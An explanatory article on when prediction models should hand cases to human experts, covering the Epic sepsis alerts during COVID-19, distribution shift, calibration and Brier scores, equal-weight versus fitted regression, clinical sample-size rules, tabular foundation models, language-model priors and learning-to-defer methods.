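# When Statistical Models Should Defer to Experts: Prediction with Few Precedents and Shifting Ground Truth

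## What it means for a model to defer to an expert

Deferral means handing a case from a model to a human expert, whose answer then replaces the model's. Banks, hospitals and courts use models that estimate the chance of an event from records of earlier cases. These records are often a good guide, but they are a poor one when few comparable cases exist, when the situation differs in kind from any on record, or when the meaning of the outcome has changed. Evidence is needed to show whether an expert does better in these cases, even though deferring to one seems natural.

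In April 2020, the University of Michigan Hospital switched off the alerts from its Epic Sepsis Model. This widely used program scores inpatients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the score is high enough. Three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient, nurses were complaining of too many alerts. Finlayson, Subbaswamy, Singh and colleagues (2021), one of whom chaired the committee that decided to switch the alerts off, explain in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the pandemic had altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

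The nurses were right about the volume of alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

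None of this settles whether switching off the model was right. The hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so their remaining patients were sicker, and Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* gives that as one reason for the jump in alerts. Sicker patients ought to produce more alerts. Wong and colleagues counted alerts but did not measure the accuracy of the model or of the clinicians' unaided judgment.

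The sepsis program is a learned model, which is a prediction rule with parameters fitted to past data. The term covers everything from a simple regression to a neural network. Mechanical prediction is a broader category that includes any method of combining information by a fixed, reproducible formula, so that the same inputs always give the same answer. Older sepsis warning systems used a short checklist of signs of inflammation, which is mechanical but not learned. Many authors call all mechanical prediction "actuarial" or "statistical", but *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reserves "actuarial" for formulas based on past rates, which excludes mechanical rules such as the income threshold for a tax credit. Expert judgment, called clinical judgment in medicine and psychology, means that a person combines the information in their head, without a fixed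 formula. The distinction depends on how the information is combined, not on who gathered it, so a formula can include a nurse's impression that a patient looks unwell.

### Deferral and its alternatives

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, build a deferring system from a classifier that predicts and a "rejector" that decides, case by case, whether the classifier or the expert will answer. Content moderation on large platforms works roughly like this. An algorithm removes the easily detected material and human moderators screen the rest.

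In an override, a person replaces an answer the model has already given, as when a doctor dismisses an alert at the bedside. It differs from deferral in practice because the person chooses which cases to override, with whatever insight or bias they have, rather than applying a rule set in advance. Michigan's decision doesn't fit either definition neatly, because it amounted to an order to defer on every patient at once.

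Both arrangements discard one of the two answers. *Should I stay or should I show* (2026) describes deferral as a mutually exclusive choice between model and human. Choosing only one can cause errors that pooling their information would avoid. Suppose patients have a condition when exactly one of two signs is present, and each sign occurs independently in half of all patients. The model sees only the laboratory sign, the doctor sees only the bedside sign, and each predicts the condition when that sign is present. Each is right half the time. Even a perfect referee, who always picks the correct answer when either party has it, fails on the quarter of patients with both signs, because model and doctor are both wrong about them. Someone who saw both signs together would never err. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) makes this point with simulated data in which machine and expert each see one feature.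 The alternative is to combine forecasts, either by averaging them or by feeding the expert's observation into the model.

Other designs fall in between. *Should I stay or should I show* describes an experiment by Noti and Chen on pretrial risk assessment. Each person first made an estimate, and a learned policy then showed them the algorithm's score only when it was likely to be more accurate than their estimate. People predicted better this way than when they always saw the score.

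A hospital that distrusts its model can also fall back on a simpler mechanical rule. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, distinguishes "proper" linear models, whose weights are chosen to predict the outcome as well as possible, from "improper" ones, whose weights are chosen some other way. The simplest improper model puts the predictors on a common scale and adds them up with equal weights.

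Finally, the system can decline to predict. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace this idea to 1970 and give two grounds for it. Ambiguity rejection applies when the model cannot recover the right relation between the measurements and the outcome, perhaps because sick and healthy patients look alike on the measurements available. Novelty rejection applies when a case is too unlike the training data. Abstaining differs from deferring because it doesn't require an expert to take over the case. On a hospital ward, however, somebody still has to decide about the patient, so an abstention tends to become a deferral even if nobody planned it.

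### Three ways for precedent to fail

Having few past cases is the least serious of the difficulties. A hospital that has treated twelve patients with a rare infection can predict little about the thirteenth, but that patient will probably resemble the others, and more records would help.

Structural novelty is a change in how outcomes come about, so that past cases no longer show how present ones will turn out. Adding more old records does not help. A model could not learn from the records of a hundred thousand patients in 2019 what a fever meant on a ward full of COVID-19 patients. With a new disease, there are few cases to learn from and older cases are misleading, which is probably why people confuse the two problems.

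The remaining difficulty concerns the ground truth, the recorded outcome against which a prediction is scored. It can move in several ways.

Sometimes an authority redefines the outcome. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) calls this a "definition-level shift" and gives the example of sepsis, whose definition moved from markers of inflammation to markers of organ dysfunction when Sepsis-3 replaced Sepsis-2. The same patient, without any change in condition, could count as a case under one set of criteria and not the other. Finlayson and colleagues give another example, the reclassification of autism in the DSM-5, the American psychiatric manual.

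In other cases the definition stays the same, but the record of outcomes may be late or may change. A prediction about reoffending, for example, cannot be scored until years after release, and statistical offices revise their first estimates of economic output. Incentives can also change what people write down. Finlayson and colleagues cite a measurable rise in documented sepsis that resulted from paying hospitals differently for sepsis than for other causes of death.

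The prediction may also change the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts that the economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this made economic forecasting impossible, because a forecast with enough authority would alter the activity it described. A traffic forecast can likewise make itself wrong. Suppose drivers on some road would lose 40 minutes if nobody warned them, and each minute of forecast delay keeps enough of them at home to cut the real delay by 0.6 minutes. A forecast of 40 minutes then produces a delay of 16. But a forecast of 25 produces a delay of 25, because 40 − 0.6 × 25 = 25. Later scholars answered Morgenstern along these lines, showing that a forecast that stays correct after people respond to it exists in principle if outcomes respond continuously to forecasts. Finding it requires knowing how people will respond, which may not be possible to learn from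 old records.

### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was fitted on and the data it is used on. The two kinds that matter most here are covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and outcome stays the same, and concept shift, in which that relation changes. The example below uses a hypothetical ward of 1,000 patients and a model whose only input is whether a patient has a fever. The model predicts a 30% chance of sepsis for patients with a fever and 5% for everyone else.

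| Situation | Patients with fever | Sepsis among them | Patients without fever | Sepsis among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records used for fitting | 200 | 60 (30%) | 800 | 40 (5%) |
| Covariate shift | 600 | 180 (30%) | 400 | 20 (5%) |
| Concept shift | 200 | 20 (10%) | 800 | 40 (5%) |

Suppose the ward sends an alert for every fever. Under covariate shift, the alerts triple even though both of the model's probabilities remain correct. Concept shift leaves the number of alerts unchanged, but the model now overstates feverish patients' risk threefold. A surge in alerts is therefore weak evidence that a model has broken. It may still be a good reason to turn the alerts off, because staff attention is limited, and Wong and colleagues note that even accurate alerts can disrupt a hospital short of resources. In their letter, Finlayson and colleagues mention both a changed patient population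 and a changed meaning of fever, so Michigan may well have had both kinds of shift.

Covariate shift is harmless in the table only because the model already had the relation right. A model fitted on very few feverish patients could have been badly wrong about them without anyone noticing until such patients became common on the ward. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) observes that much of the research has nonetheless concentrated on covariate shift.

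*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) lists one more kind, prior probability shift, in which the outcome becomes more or less common while cases with each outcome look the same as before. Its example is a model trained on equal numbers of infected and healthy people and then used on the general public. If a test catches 90% of infections and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people, 90% of those who test positive in the balanced study are infected. Where only 1% of people carry the infection, only about 8% of those who test positive are infected, because 1,000 tests yield 9 true positives and 99 false ones.

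Authors use all these names loosely, and Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) tried to impose a common vocabulary in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*. The names describe patterns in data, not their causes. Structural novelty typically appears as concept shift, but so does a redefined outcome, which involves no change in the disease itself. After a redefinition, a hospital can sometimes relabel its old records under the new criteria and refit the model. After a real change in the disease, it has to wait for data from new patients.

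### Scoring the predictions

Comparing a model with an expert requires a score, and the usual scores measure different things. Suppose a model estimates five patients' probabilities of sepsis as 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, and the first and third patients turn out to have it.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The five probabilities average 0.4, and two of the five patients had sepsis, so the forecasts match the outcomes on average, which is the weakest form of calibration. A stricter form requires that about 60% of all patients given a probability of 0.6 have sepsis, and five patients are far too few to check that.

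Discrimination is a model's ability to rank patients who have sepsis above those who do not. Pairing each of the two sepsis patients with each of the three others gives six pairs. The sepsis patient has the higher probability in five of them. In the sixth, the third patient, who has sepsis, is at 0.4, and the second, who does not, is at 0.6. The AUC is the share of pairs ordered correctly, here 5/6 or 0.83. It is 0.5 for a model that ranks no better than chance and 1 for a perfect ranking.

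The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probabilities and the outcomes, with outcomes coded 1 or 0, and lower is better:

Brier score = (0.2² + 0.6² + 0.6² + 0.1² + 0.1²) / 5 = 0.156

Predicting the average risk of 0.4 for all five patients would have given a Brier score of 0.24. That benchmark depends on how common the outcome is and reaches 0.25 when half of all cases are positive, so Brier scores from different populations cannot be compared directly.

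*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) shows that dividing every predicted probability by 100 leaves the AUC unchanged, even though the sickest patients then get a predicted risk of at most 1%. In its example, the AUC stays at 0.83 while the Brier score worsens to 0.395. The Brier score also rewards honest forecasts. If 30% of patients with some set of symptoms have sepsis, a forecast of 0.3 has the best expected score for that group.

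All these scores take the ground truth as given, which is a problem when predictions influence outcomes. If doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor predicted outcome and those patients then do badly, the prediction comes true and the model's discrimination looks excellent. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) proves that such models can keep good discrimination after deployment while doing harm. Conversely, a model that prompts doctors to save high-risk patients can look worse after deployment because the patients it flagged survived.

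### The broken leg

The standard argument for letting people overrule formulas comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* mostly argued for the formulas. In Recht's retelling, an actuarial table gives Professor Glotz a 90% chance of going to the movies on any Friday. This Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this will put the chance near zero, but the table's estimate will still be 90%. A broken-leg case is one in which a rare, decisive fact is missing from the model.

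The story caught on because nobody disputes the answer and no table could list every mishap that might keep a man at home. Defenders of discretion could also use it to claim a right of veto while conceding that formulas do better on average. Earlier defenders had claimed more than a veto. The psychologist Gordon Allport denied that a particular delinquent from a broken home had an 80% chance of reoffending just because 80% of such delinquents did, arguing that each person's future depends on that person's own life. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill had a good reply to this sort of argument, which was that if every patient is unique, the doctor's past experience is as useless as the statistician's.

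Meehl accepted that a clinician could overrule the actuarial table in a case like the broken leg, but he set a condition. Somebody should record how often the clinician is right when saying that a case is different, and ignore the clinician if the table does better in those cases. People may see exceptions where there are none, and later experiments on overrides have tested this possibility.

The story is also an extreme case, which makes overriding the model look better than it usually is. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) treats the expert's extra knowledge as a private signal, and finds that relying on the model's probability is worst when that signal reveals the outcome completely and the model's own inputs reveal nothing. A broken leg comes close to revealing the outcome, but most private signals are weaker. Suppose Glotz has a cold instead, and that colds are three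 times as common on the Fridays he stays in as on the Fridays he goes out. The odds of a visit drop from 9:1 to 3:1, which is still a 75% chance. A friend who heard him sneeze and predicted a night at home would be wrong three times in four. The friend should combine the sneeze with the table instead of ignoring the table.

A more serious difference between a new disease and a broken leg is that doctors have no experience of how the new disease progresses. Everybody knows from experience that a broken leg will probably keep someone home for the evening. In March 2020, a doctor could see that Covid patients were unusual but didn't know what would happen to them. Recht briefly acknowledges that if outcomes are completely unlike past experience, neither the clinician nor the actuary can predict them.

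A decline in a model's accuracy is not in itself a reason to hand its cases to an expert. Suppose a new disease raises a model's error rate from 10% to 30% and the doctors' from 15% to 35%. Switching to the doctors would still increase errors. Under Mozannar and Sontag's condition, the system should defer only where the model's expected error is higher than the expert's. An average over all patients cannot show where that is, because ordinary patients far outnumber the unusual ones. The decision to defer therefore depends on whether the expert is better than the model in the cases where the model is weak, which is a narrower question than whether experts or formulas predict better.

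## What small samples do to fitted models

A model can predict poorly simply because its builders had few cases to fit it on. If a hospital fits the same regression to two batches of 30 patients, it gets two different formulas, and so two different predictions for the next patient, even though the disease hasn't changed. In simple settings, anyone can calculate how much this instability adds to the prediction error. The calculation also suggests ways to reduce the error without calling in an expert.

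### Noise, bias and variance

The expected squared error of a prediction splits into three parts:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the scatter in outcomes among people with identical measurements, and no formula based on those measurements can remove it. Bias is the gap between the true average outcome and the method's prediction averaged over all the samples the hospital might have drawn. Variance is how much the prediction changes from one sample to the next.

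Suppose an outcome really is a weighted sum of p predictors plus noise with variance σ², and the predictors follow a bell curve around zero, so that the formula needs no intercept. Least squares, the standard way to fit a regression, then has no bias. Its estimated weights still scatter around the true ones, with covariance σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹, where X is the table of n cases by p predictors. Averaging the resulting prediction error over new cases, and then over all the tables X that might have turned up, gives the error that fitting adds to the noise:

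excess error = σ² × p / (n − p − 1)

With six predictors and 30 cases, this is 6/23, or 26%, of the noise variance. It is 2% with 300 cases and 200% with ten.

Equal weights avoid nearly all of this because they require estimating only one number from the data, the factor that converts the sum of the predictors into the units of the outcome. But they introduce a bias that no amount of data removes, because the true weights are rarely equal. If the bias adds error equal to 10% of the noise variance, equal weights predict better until 6/(n − 7) falls to 10%, at 67 cases. Including the error in the conversion factor lowers that threshold to about 57.

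A bias of that size is not far-fetched. Take six uncorrelated predictors, three of which matter twice as much as the other three. Equal weights then capture 90% of the variance that the best weights explain. If the best weights explain half of the outcome's variance, the lost tenth comes to exactly 10% of the noise. The same arithmetic, again ignoring the conversion factor, gives the sample size below which equal weights win in other situations:

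| Variance the best weights explain | Three predictors matter twice as much as the other three | All six matter equally, but one enters with the wrong sign | Only one of the six matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 547 | 104 | 72 |
| 20% | 247 | 50 | 36 |
| 50% | 67 | 18 | 14 |
| 80% | 22 | 10 | 9 |

Equal weights do best when the outcome is hard to predict. If most of the outcome is noise, the noise badly distorts the fitted weights, while equal weights lose only a little signal. A wrong sign greatly reduces accuracy in every case, so somebody has to know whether each predictor is positively or negatively related to the outcome.

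### The dispute over equal weights

Dawes collected studies in which judges, equal weights and regression had all predicted the same outcomes. His table shows how well each method's predictions correlated with the actual outcomes. A "model of the judge" is a regression fitted to a judge's ratings and used in the judge's place. The regression column gives correlations for cases not used to fit the regression.

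| Prediction | Cases and predictors | Judges | Models of the judges | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 861 patients, 11 test scores | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, judged by Illinois students | 90 students, 10 predictors | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| First-year grades, judged by Oregon students | the same 90 students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
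| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 111 students, 3 predictors | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Regression comes out ahead with 78 patients per test score and behind with nine students per predictor, much as the variance argument implies. The faculty ratings also fit this pattern, because Dawes fitted those weights on only half the sample, which left about 18 students per predictor. His figure of 0.19 for the admissions committee is less reliable than the rest, because only 23 of the 111 students had comparable committee ratings.

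According to Dawes, fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per predictor to do as well as equal weights. Wainer wrote in 1976 that equal weights are unaffected by outliers in the original sample and almost never give drastically worse results than least squares. Equal weights can work well even when the formula is wrong. In an artificial task that Dawes cites, the experimenters computed the outcome by multiplying measurements in pairs, and the sum of the measurements still had a correlation of 0.97 with it.

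Dana and Dawes (2004), in *The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Predictions*, drew small samples from large real and synthetic datasets, derived weights from each sample in several ways, and checked which weights predicted best across the full dataset. They advised social scientists not to predict with regression weights unless they have more than 100 cases per predictor or expect extremely small errors by the standards of their field, and few social scientists meet either condition.

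The blog post *Notes on "The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression"* objects that Dana and Dawes tested fitted weights on data that included the sample used to fit them. That overlap should have helped regression, if anything, since fitted weights do best on their own sample. The post's better objection is that equal weights ignore the data and experts had supplied their signs, which regression had to estimate.

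Nelson (2018) repeated part of Dana and Dawes's work in a doctoral dissertation, *Simpler Isn't Better*, and gave nearly the opposite advice. When he restricted the simulations to values he considered plausible in social science, equal weights could perform quite differently from how Dana and Dawes had described. He recommends ordinary regression except in the very rare case that a researcher has strong prior knowledge of how the model's parameters relate to each other.

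Both sides can be right about their own simulations. A threshold of 100 cases per predictor means 600 cases for six predictors, and the first table comes near that figure only where the predictors explain a tenth of the variance in the outcome and their true weights are not very unequal. Where one predictor dominates or the outcome is fairly predictable, regression predicts better with only a few dozen cases. The two sides therefore disagree about what typical data look like. A researcher with 40 cases can't settle this from that sample, because it is too small to give good estimates of either the weights or the share of variance explained.

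Penalized regression can provide a compromise between equal weights and fully fitted ones. It penalizes large weights, which usually pulls them towards zero, but *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature* (2019) shows how to make standard software pull them towards each other instead. The weights then stay nearly equal when there is little data and move away from equality when there is more.

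### Rare outcomes and expert priors

With a yes-or-no outcome, the number of events matters as well as the number of patients. Suppose a hospital has treated 20 patients for a rare infection and none has died. The observed death rate is zero, but if the true rate is p, the probability of 20 survivors in a row is (1 − p)²⁰, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 14%. The records are therefore consistent with both a harmless disease and one that kills one patient in eight.

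A doctor who knows related infections may be able to narrow this down. Suppose she puts the risk of a complication at 5%, about as confidently as if she had seen it in one of 20 patients. A Beta(1, 19) distribution expresses that opinion, and its two numbers work like counts of imaginary patients with and without the complication. If two of the next ten real patients have it, the counts become 3 and 27 and the estimate rises to 3/30, or 10%, compared with 20% from the real patients alone.

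Her prior can improve the estimate even if it is wrong. If the true risk is 10%, twice her guess, the blended estimate from ten patients has less than a quarter of the mean squared error of the raw proportion. If the true risk is 30%, blending increases the mean squared error from 0.021 to 0.030. The estimate also depends on how much weight she gives her prior. If she had given the same 5% the weight of 200 patients, the two complications in ten would have moved the estimate only to 5.7%.

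Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, give the matching condition for regression weights when the predictors are standardized and uncorrelated and the noise variance is σ². If the expert's guess misses the true weight by δ and the expert states a variance of τ² around the guess, the prior beats least squares at every sample size when δ² is at most 2τ². When δ² is larger, the prior beats least squares only up to σ²/(δ² − 2τ²) cases. For example, with a noise variance of 1 and a miss of 0.3, an expert who states a standard deviation of 0.1 helps up to 14 cases and does harm after that. An expert who makes the same miss but states a standard deviation of 0.25 helps at any sample size.

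### How many patients a clinical model needs

Medical statisticians use this trade-off to set minimum sample sizes. The traditional rule is ten events per predictor. Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2020), in *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model*, consider it too simple, because the number needed also depends on how common the outcome is and how well the predictors explain it. They calculate four minimum sample sizes and use the largest.

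One calculation asks for enough patients to pin down the overall risk to within five percentage points, which takes 385 if half of all patients have the outcome. Another limits the average error in individual risks, and a third limits how far the model's apparent fit exceeds its real fit. The remaining one deals with overfitting, which makes predictions too extreme, too near 1 for high-risk patients and too near 0 for low-risk ones. Statisticians correct for it by multiplying the weights by a shrinkage factor S below 1, and the rule demands enough patients that S need be no lower than 0.9:

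n = p / [(S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S)]

Here p is the number of weights to estimate, and R² measures how much the model explains. With 20 weights and an R² of 0.1, the formula gives 1,698 patients. If 30% of them have the outcome, that is about 25 events per weight, two and a half times as many as the old rule requires.

Riley, Ensor and colleagues point out that the shrinkage factor has to be estimated from the same small dataset as the model, so shrinking harder is not a reliable substitute for data from more patients. When a model looks excellent by luck in a small sample, the estimated correction is usually too mild, so shrinkage tends to fail when it is needed most.

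Riley, Whittle and colleagues (2026), in *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm*, simulated what happens below the minimum sample size. Their example predicts adverse outcomes in women with pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and the minimum for a model with ten weights is 456 women. They fitted 1,000 models to samples of that size and another 1,000 to samples of 75. The calibration slope is 1 for a well-calibrated model and below 1 when predictions are too extreme. For ordinary logistic regression, it averaged 0.89 with 456 women and 0.45 with 75. In the smaller samples, the 95% interval for an individual woman's risk was on average 66 percentage points wide.

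They also report net benefit, which at their treatment threshold of 50% is the share of women correctly flagged as high-risk minus the share wrongly flagged. In this population 68% have an adverse outcome, so flagging everyone gives a net benefit of 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36. The regressions built on 75 women also averaged 0.36, compared with 0.40 for those built on 456 and 0.41 for the true model. On average, then, fitting a regression to data on 75 women did no better at this threshold than flagging everyone.

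Meeting the minimum sample size doesn't guarantee a good model. At 456 women, only 36% of the ordinary regressions had a slope between 0.9 and 1.1. In *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models*, Pavlou, Omar and Ambler (2025) explain that the rule targets the average over many possible samples, whereas a hospital has only one. They want enough patients to make an acceptable model likely, and they warn that the overfitting formula gives too small a sample when the AUC is 0.8 or higher.

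Most published models don't meet even the weaker standard. A systematic review, *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models*, could calculate the minimum sample size for 94 studies, and 69 of them fell below it. In radiomics, which takes its predictors from medical scans, *Overlooked and underpowered* found a median shortfall of 268 patients.

### Models pre-trained on synthetic tables

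Another response to small tables is to build a prior into the model before adding any patient data. TabPFN, which became widely known through a 2025 paper in *Nature*, is a neural network trained on huge numbers of artificial tables, which act as a prior about how columns of data tend to relate. The user supplies the whole table of past cases together with the new case, and the network returns a prediction in one pass, without fitting any weights to that table. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the first version handled 1,000 rows and the current one handles a million. The current version also ranks first on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets.

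Tabular foundation models can predict much better than ordinary regression when data are scarce. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) compared how well different methods predict the share of a loan that lenders lose after a default. With datasets of 130 observations, TabPFN-3 explained 45% of the variance and linear regression explained 17%. The gap was much smaller for predicting default itself, where TabPFN-3 had an AUC of 0.700 and logistic regression had 0.673 with 750 observations.

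Calibration is harder to check, because real records show whether a patient died but not what the risk was. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) therefore uses simulated patients with known risks. It compares three pre-trained models with a penalized logistic regression on samples of 200 to 3,000 patients. In 44 of the 48 main scenarios, the calibration error of TabPFN-3.5 matched the regression's within a margin fixed in advance. TabPFN-3.5 was better calibrated in the other four, all of which had 200 patients and an event rate of 3%, or about six events. In 1,000 randomly drawn designs, the pre-trained models beat the regression by more than the margin 25% to 38% of the time, mostly when samples were small and predictors were many, and never lost by that much.

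So the built-in prior helps most where the variance argument implies it should, but it does not make up for having too few events. At a 3% event rate, neither TabPFN-3.5 nor the regression achieved acceptable calibration more than half the time, even with samples of 3,000 patients. Adjusting a model's probabilities using a small sample can also make calibration worse. In one scenario, Ebrahim adjusted TabPFN-3.5's probabilities using 100 local patients, and the calibration error more than doubled.

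### Priors from language models

Interviewing specialists takes weeks, so several groups have asked language models for priors instead. The researcher describes the problem and the predictors, and the language model returns a likely value and a range for each weight. *AutoElicit* (2024) reports better predictions from few labelled cases, including on a private dataset about urinary tract infections. *How many patients could we save with LLM priors?* (2025) examines adverse events in clinical trials. Models with language-model priors and 80% of the data did at least as well as models with conventional priors from earlier studies and all of the data. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025) found no improvement, and many of the suggested priors were overconfident.

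In a harder test, Zou and Liu compared these priors with the best classical methods, which shrink weights towards zero. Their data included 1,434 New York home sales from May and June 2026 that no language model could have memorized. Most of their results come from one small Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. With 20 sales to learn from, its priors cut the prediction error by 5.8%. The gain fell to 2.2% at 50 sales and disappeared by 100. On 18 further datasets, again with 20 cases each, the priors clearly helped on six, by 2% to 7%, and hurt on four, by 9% to 57%. Two of those four were synthetic datasets whose descriptions were unrelated to how the numbers were generated.

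In three problems built from physics and economics formulas that the prompts did not state, the language model got the sign of every relevant predictor right and gave every irrelevant one a weight of zero, but it got the sizes of the other weights wrong. This is close to what Dawes thought human experts contribute. In his view, they know which variables to look at and whether each should raise or lower the prediction, but they are much worse at combining them.

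Agreement between language models is weak evidence that a prior is right. *Large Language Model-Derived Priors Can Improve Bayesian Survival Analyses* (2025) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok gave nearly equivalent estimates for glioblastoma, a brain cancer, and notes that three human experts would be unlikely to agree so well. A radiation oncologist also judged the priors sensible, which is stronger evidence. Zou and Liu found that language models' errors correlate at 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, rewordings of the question and different companies' models. If errors correlate at 0.95, averaging 20 answers still leaves 95% of a single answer's error variance. Much of the shared error arose because the language models estimated each predictor's association with the outcome on its own, whereas a regression weight should measure that association with the other predictors held fixed.

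The ranges that language models state are no more reliable. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) found them far too narrow. According to figures Zou and Liu cite from it, ranges that should have contained the truth 95% of the time did so 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model. Conformal prediction, which widens ranges according to past errors, can correct this, but it uses up cases that a small study can hardly spare. Zou and Liu instead keep the language model's central guess and use the data to determine how much to trust it. In a test with deliberately random true weights, this cut the harm from a misleading prior to about a quarter of what it had been.

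### What to try before an unaided expert

Having few cases is a reason to distrust fitted weights, but it doesn't mean a person should combine the evidence in their head. A doctor who has seen twelve patients with a rare infection has also learned from only twelve outcomes. Her advantage is what she knows from elsewhere, such as which symptoms matter and roughly how common complications are. Equal weights can use her knowledge of which symptoms matter, and a stated prior can use both. In Dawes's table, the judges did worse than equal weights in every row, including the two with only nine students per predictor.

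The simpler formula can just repeat the latest figure, for example to forecast next week's influenza visits. The blog post on Dana and Dawes suggests using scarce cases to test such a rule instead of fitting a better one. That is sensible for a hospital with 20 patients on record, although 20 correct predictions in a row would still be compatible with an error rate of 14%.

The doctor may also have noticed something at the bedside that neither the formula nor the prior includes. That can justify deferring to her, but the justification doesn't depend on the sample being small. It would be just as strong if the hospital had 20,000 patients on record.

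## The rule for deferring, and what shift does to it

What a doctor notices at the bedside justifies handing her a case only if it makes her more accurate than the model, and by enough to repay her time. For a case with measurements x, the rule is to defer when

model's expected loss at x > expert's expected loss at x + cost of asking

A loss is a number for how bad a result is. In the simplest version, a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer has a loss of 0, so the expected loss is the chance of being wrong. Suppose a model gives a patient a 70% chance of sepsis. It predicts sepsis and has a 30% chance of being wrong. The doctor has misdiagnosed 20% of patients with the same measurements, and the hospital assigns a consultation a loss of 0.05. Since 0.30 is more than 0.20 + 0.05, the model should defer to the doctor.

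Whether to defer can depend on how much worse some mistakes are than others. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of sepsis, and a doctor catches 90% of sepsis cases among such patients but also suspects sepsis in 30% of those without it. If all mistakes count the same, the model should predict no sepsis, which is wrong 20% of the time. The doctor is wrong 26% of the time (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3), so the hospital should use the model's prediction. If a missed case counts ten times as much as a false alarm, the model should predict sepsis, for an expected loss of 0.8. The doctor's expected loss is 0.2 × 0.1 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44, so the hospital should ask her if asking adds a loss of less than 0.36.

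### From rejecting cases to learning when to defer

The rule grew out of an older one for systems that may decline to answer. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, by Chow (1970), set out the best way to trade errors against rejected cases. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes a version in which each rejection carries a fixed penalty, and the system should abstain whenever the expected loss from answering exceeds that penalty. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a penalty of 0.1, the system answers only when it is at least 90% sure.

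Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from the rejections alone. If the model's probabilities are right, the cases it answers with 93% confidence are wrong 7% of the time, and averaging these rates over all the cases it answers gives the error rate before any outcomes are known. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

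A fixed penalty for deferring suits a referral that always ends in the right answer, such as a slow but definitive laboratory test. But doctors make mistakes, and they make more on some patients than on others. Mozannar and Sontag therefore replaced the fixed penalty with the expert's expected loss, and showed how to learn the resulting rule from past cases. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, credit them with the first training objective for this problem whose optimum is provably the right rule.

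Each training case consists of the measurements, the true outcome and the expert's answer. A single network produces a score for every possible answer and one extra score for deferring, and the software converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. The loss on one case is

−log(share of the true answer) − log(share of deferring), with the second term only if the expert was right

Training therefore always raises the share of the true answer, and also raises the share of deferring when the expert got the case right. For the patient with a 70% chance of sepsis and a doctor who is right 80% of the time, the best possible shares are 0.7/1.8 (0.39) for sepsis, 0.3/1.8 (0.17) for no sepsis and 0.8/1.8 (0.44) for deferring. The system defers because that share is the largest. With enough data and a flexible enough network, this procedure reproduces the ideal rule for every patient, ignoring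 the cost of asking.

A simpler approach is to fit one model to the outcomes and another to the expert's accuracy, then compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag show how this can go wrong. Suppose the expert judges the larger of two groups perfectly, and the classifier can only separate cases with a straight line. A line fitted to everyone may suit neither group, but the classifier can be fitted to the smaller group alone if the expert handles the larger one. In 200 simulations of this kind, a version of their method that ignored cases the expert had got right beat the simpler approach by an average of 6.4 percentage points. In a test on small photographs with an expert simulated from real people's labels, the combined system was right 96.3% of the time, compared with 95.2% for the simulated expert alone.

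If the two parts are trained together, the classifier may never learn the cases it leaves to the expert. This matters for unfamiliar cases, because the classifier is a poor substitute if the expert turns out to be bad at them too.

### The records a new domain lacks

In April 2020 no hospital could have trained such a system for COVID-19 patients. Training would have required hundreds of patients with known outcomes and, for each, a doctor's prediction written down before the outcome was known. Hospitals routinely record outcomes, but they much less often record what a doctor would have predicted without the model.

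Mozannar and Sontag's error bound suggests that learning when to defer takes more data than learning when to abstain. One term in the bound behaves as though the sample contained only half as many cases as the expert got wrong, so a more accurate expert leaves fewer cases to learn from. With 1,000 cases and an expert who is wrong about 5% of them, that is 25 cases.

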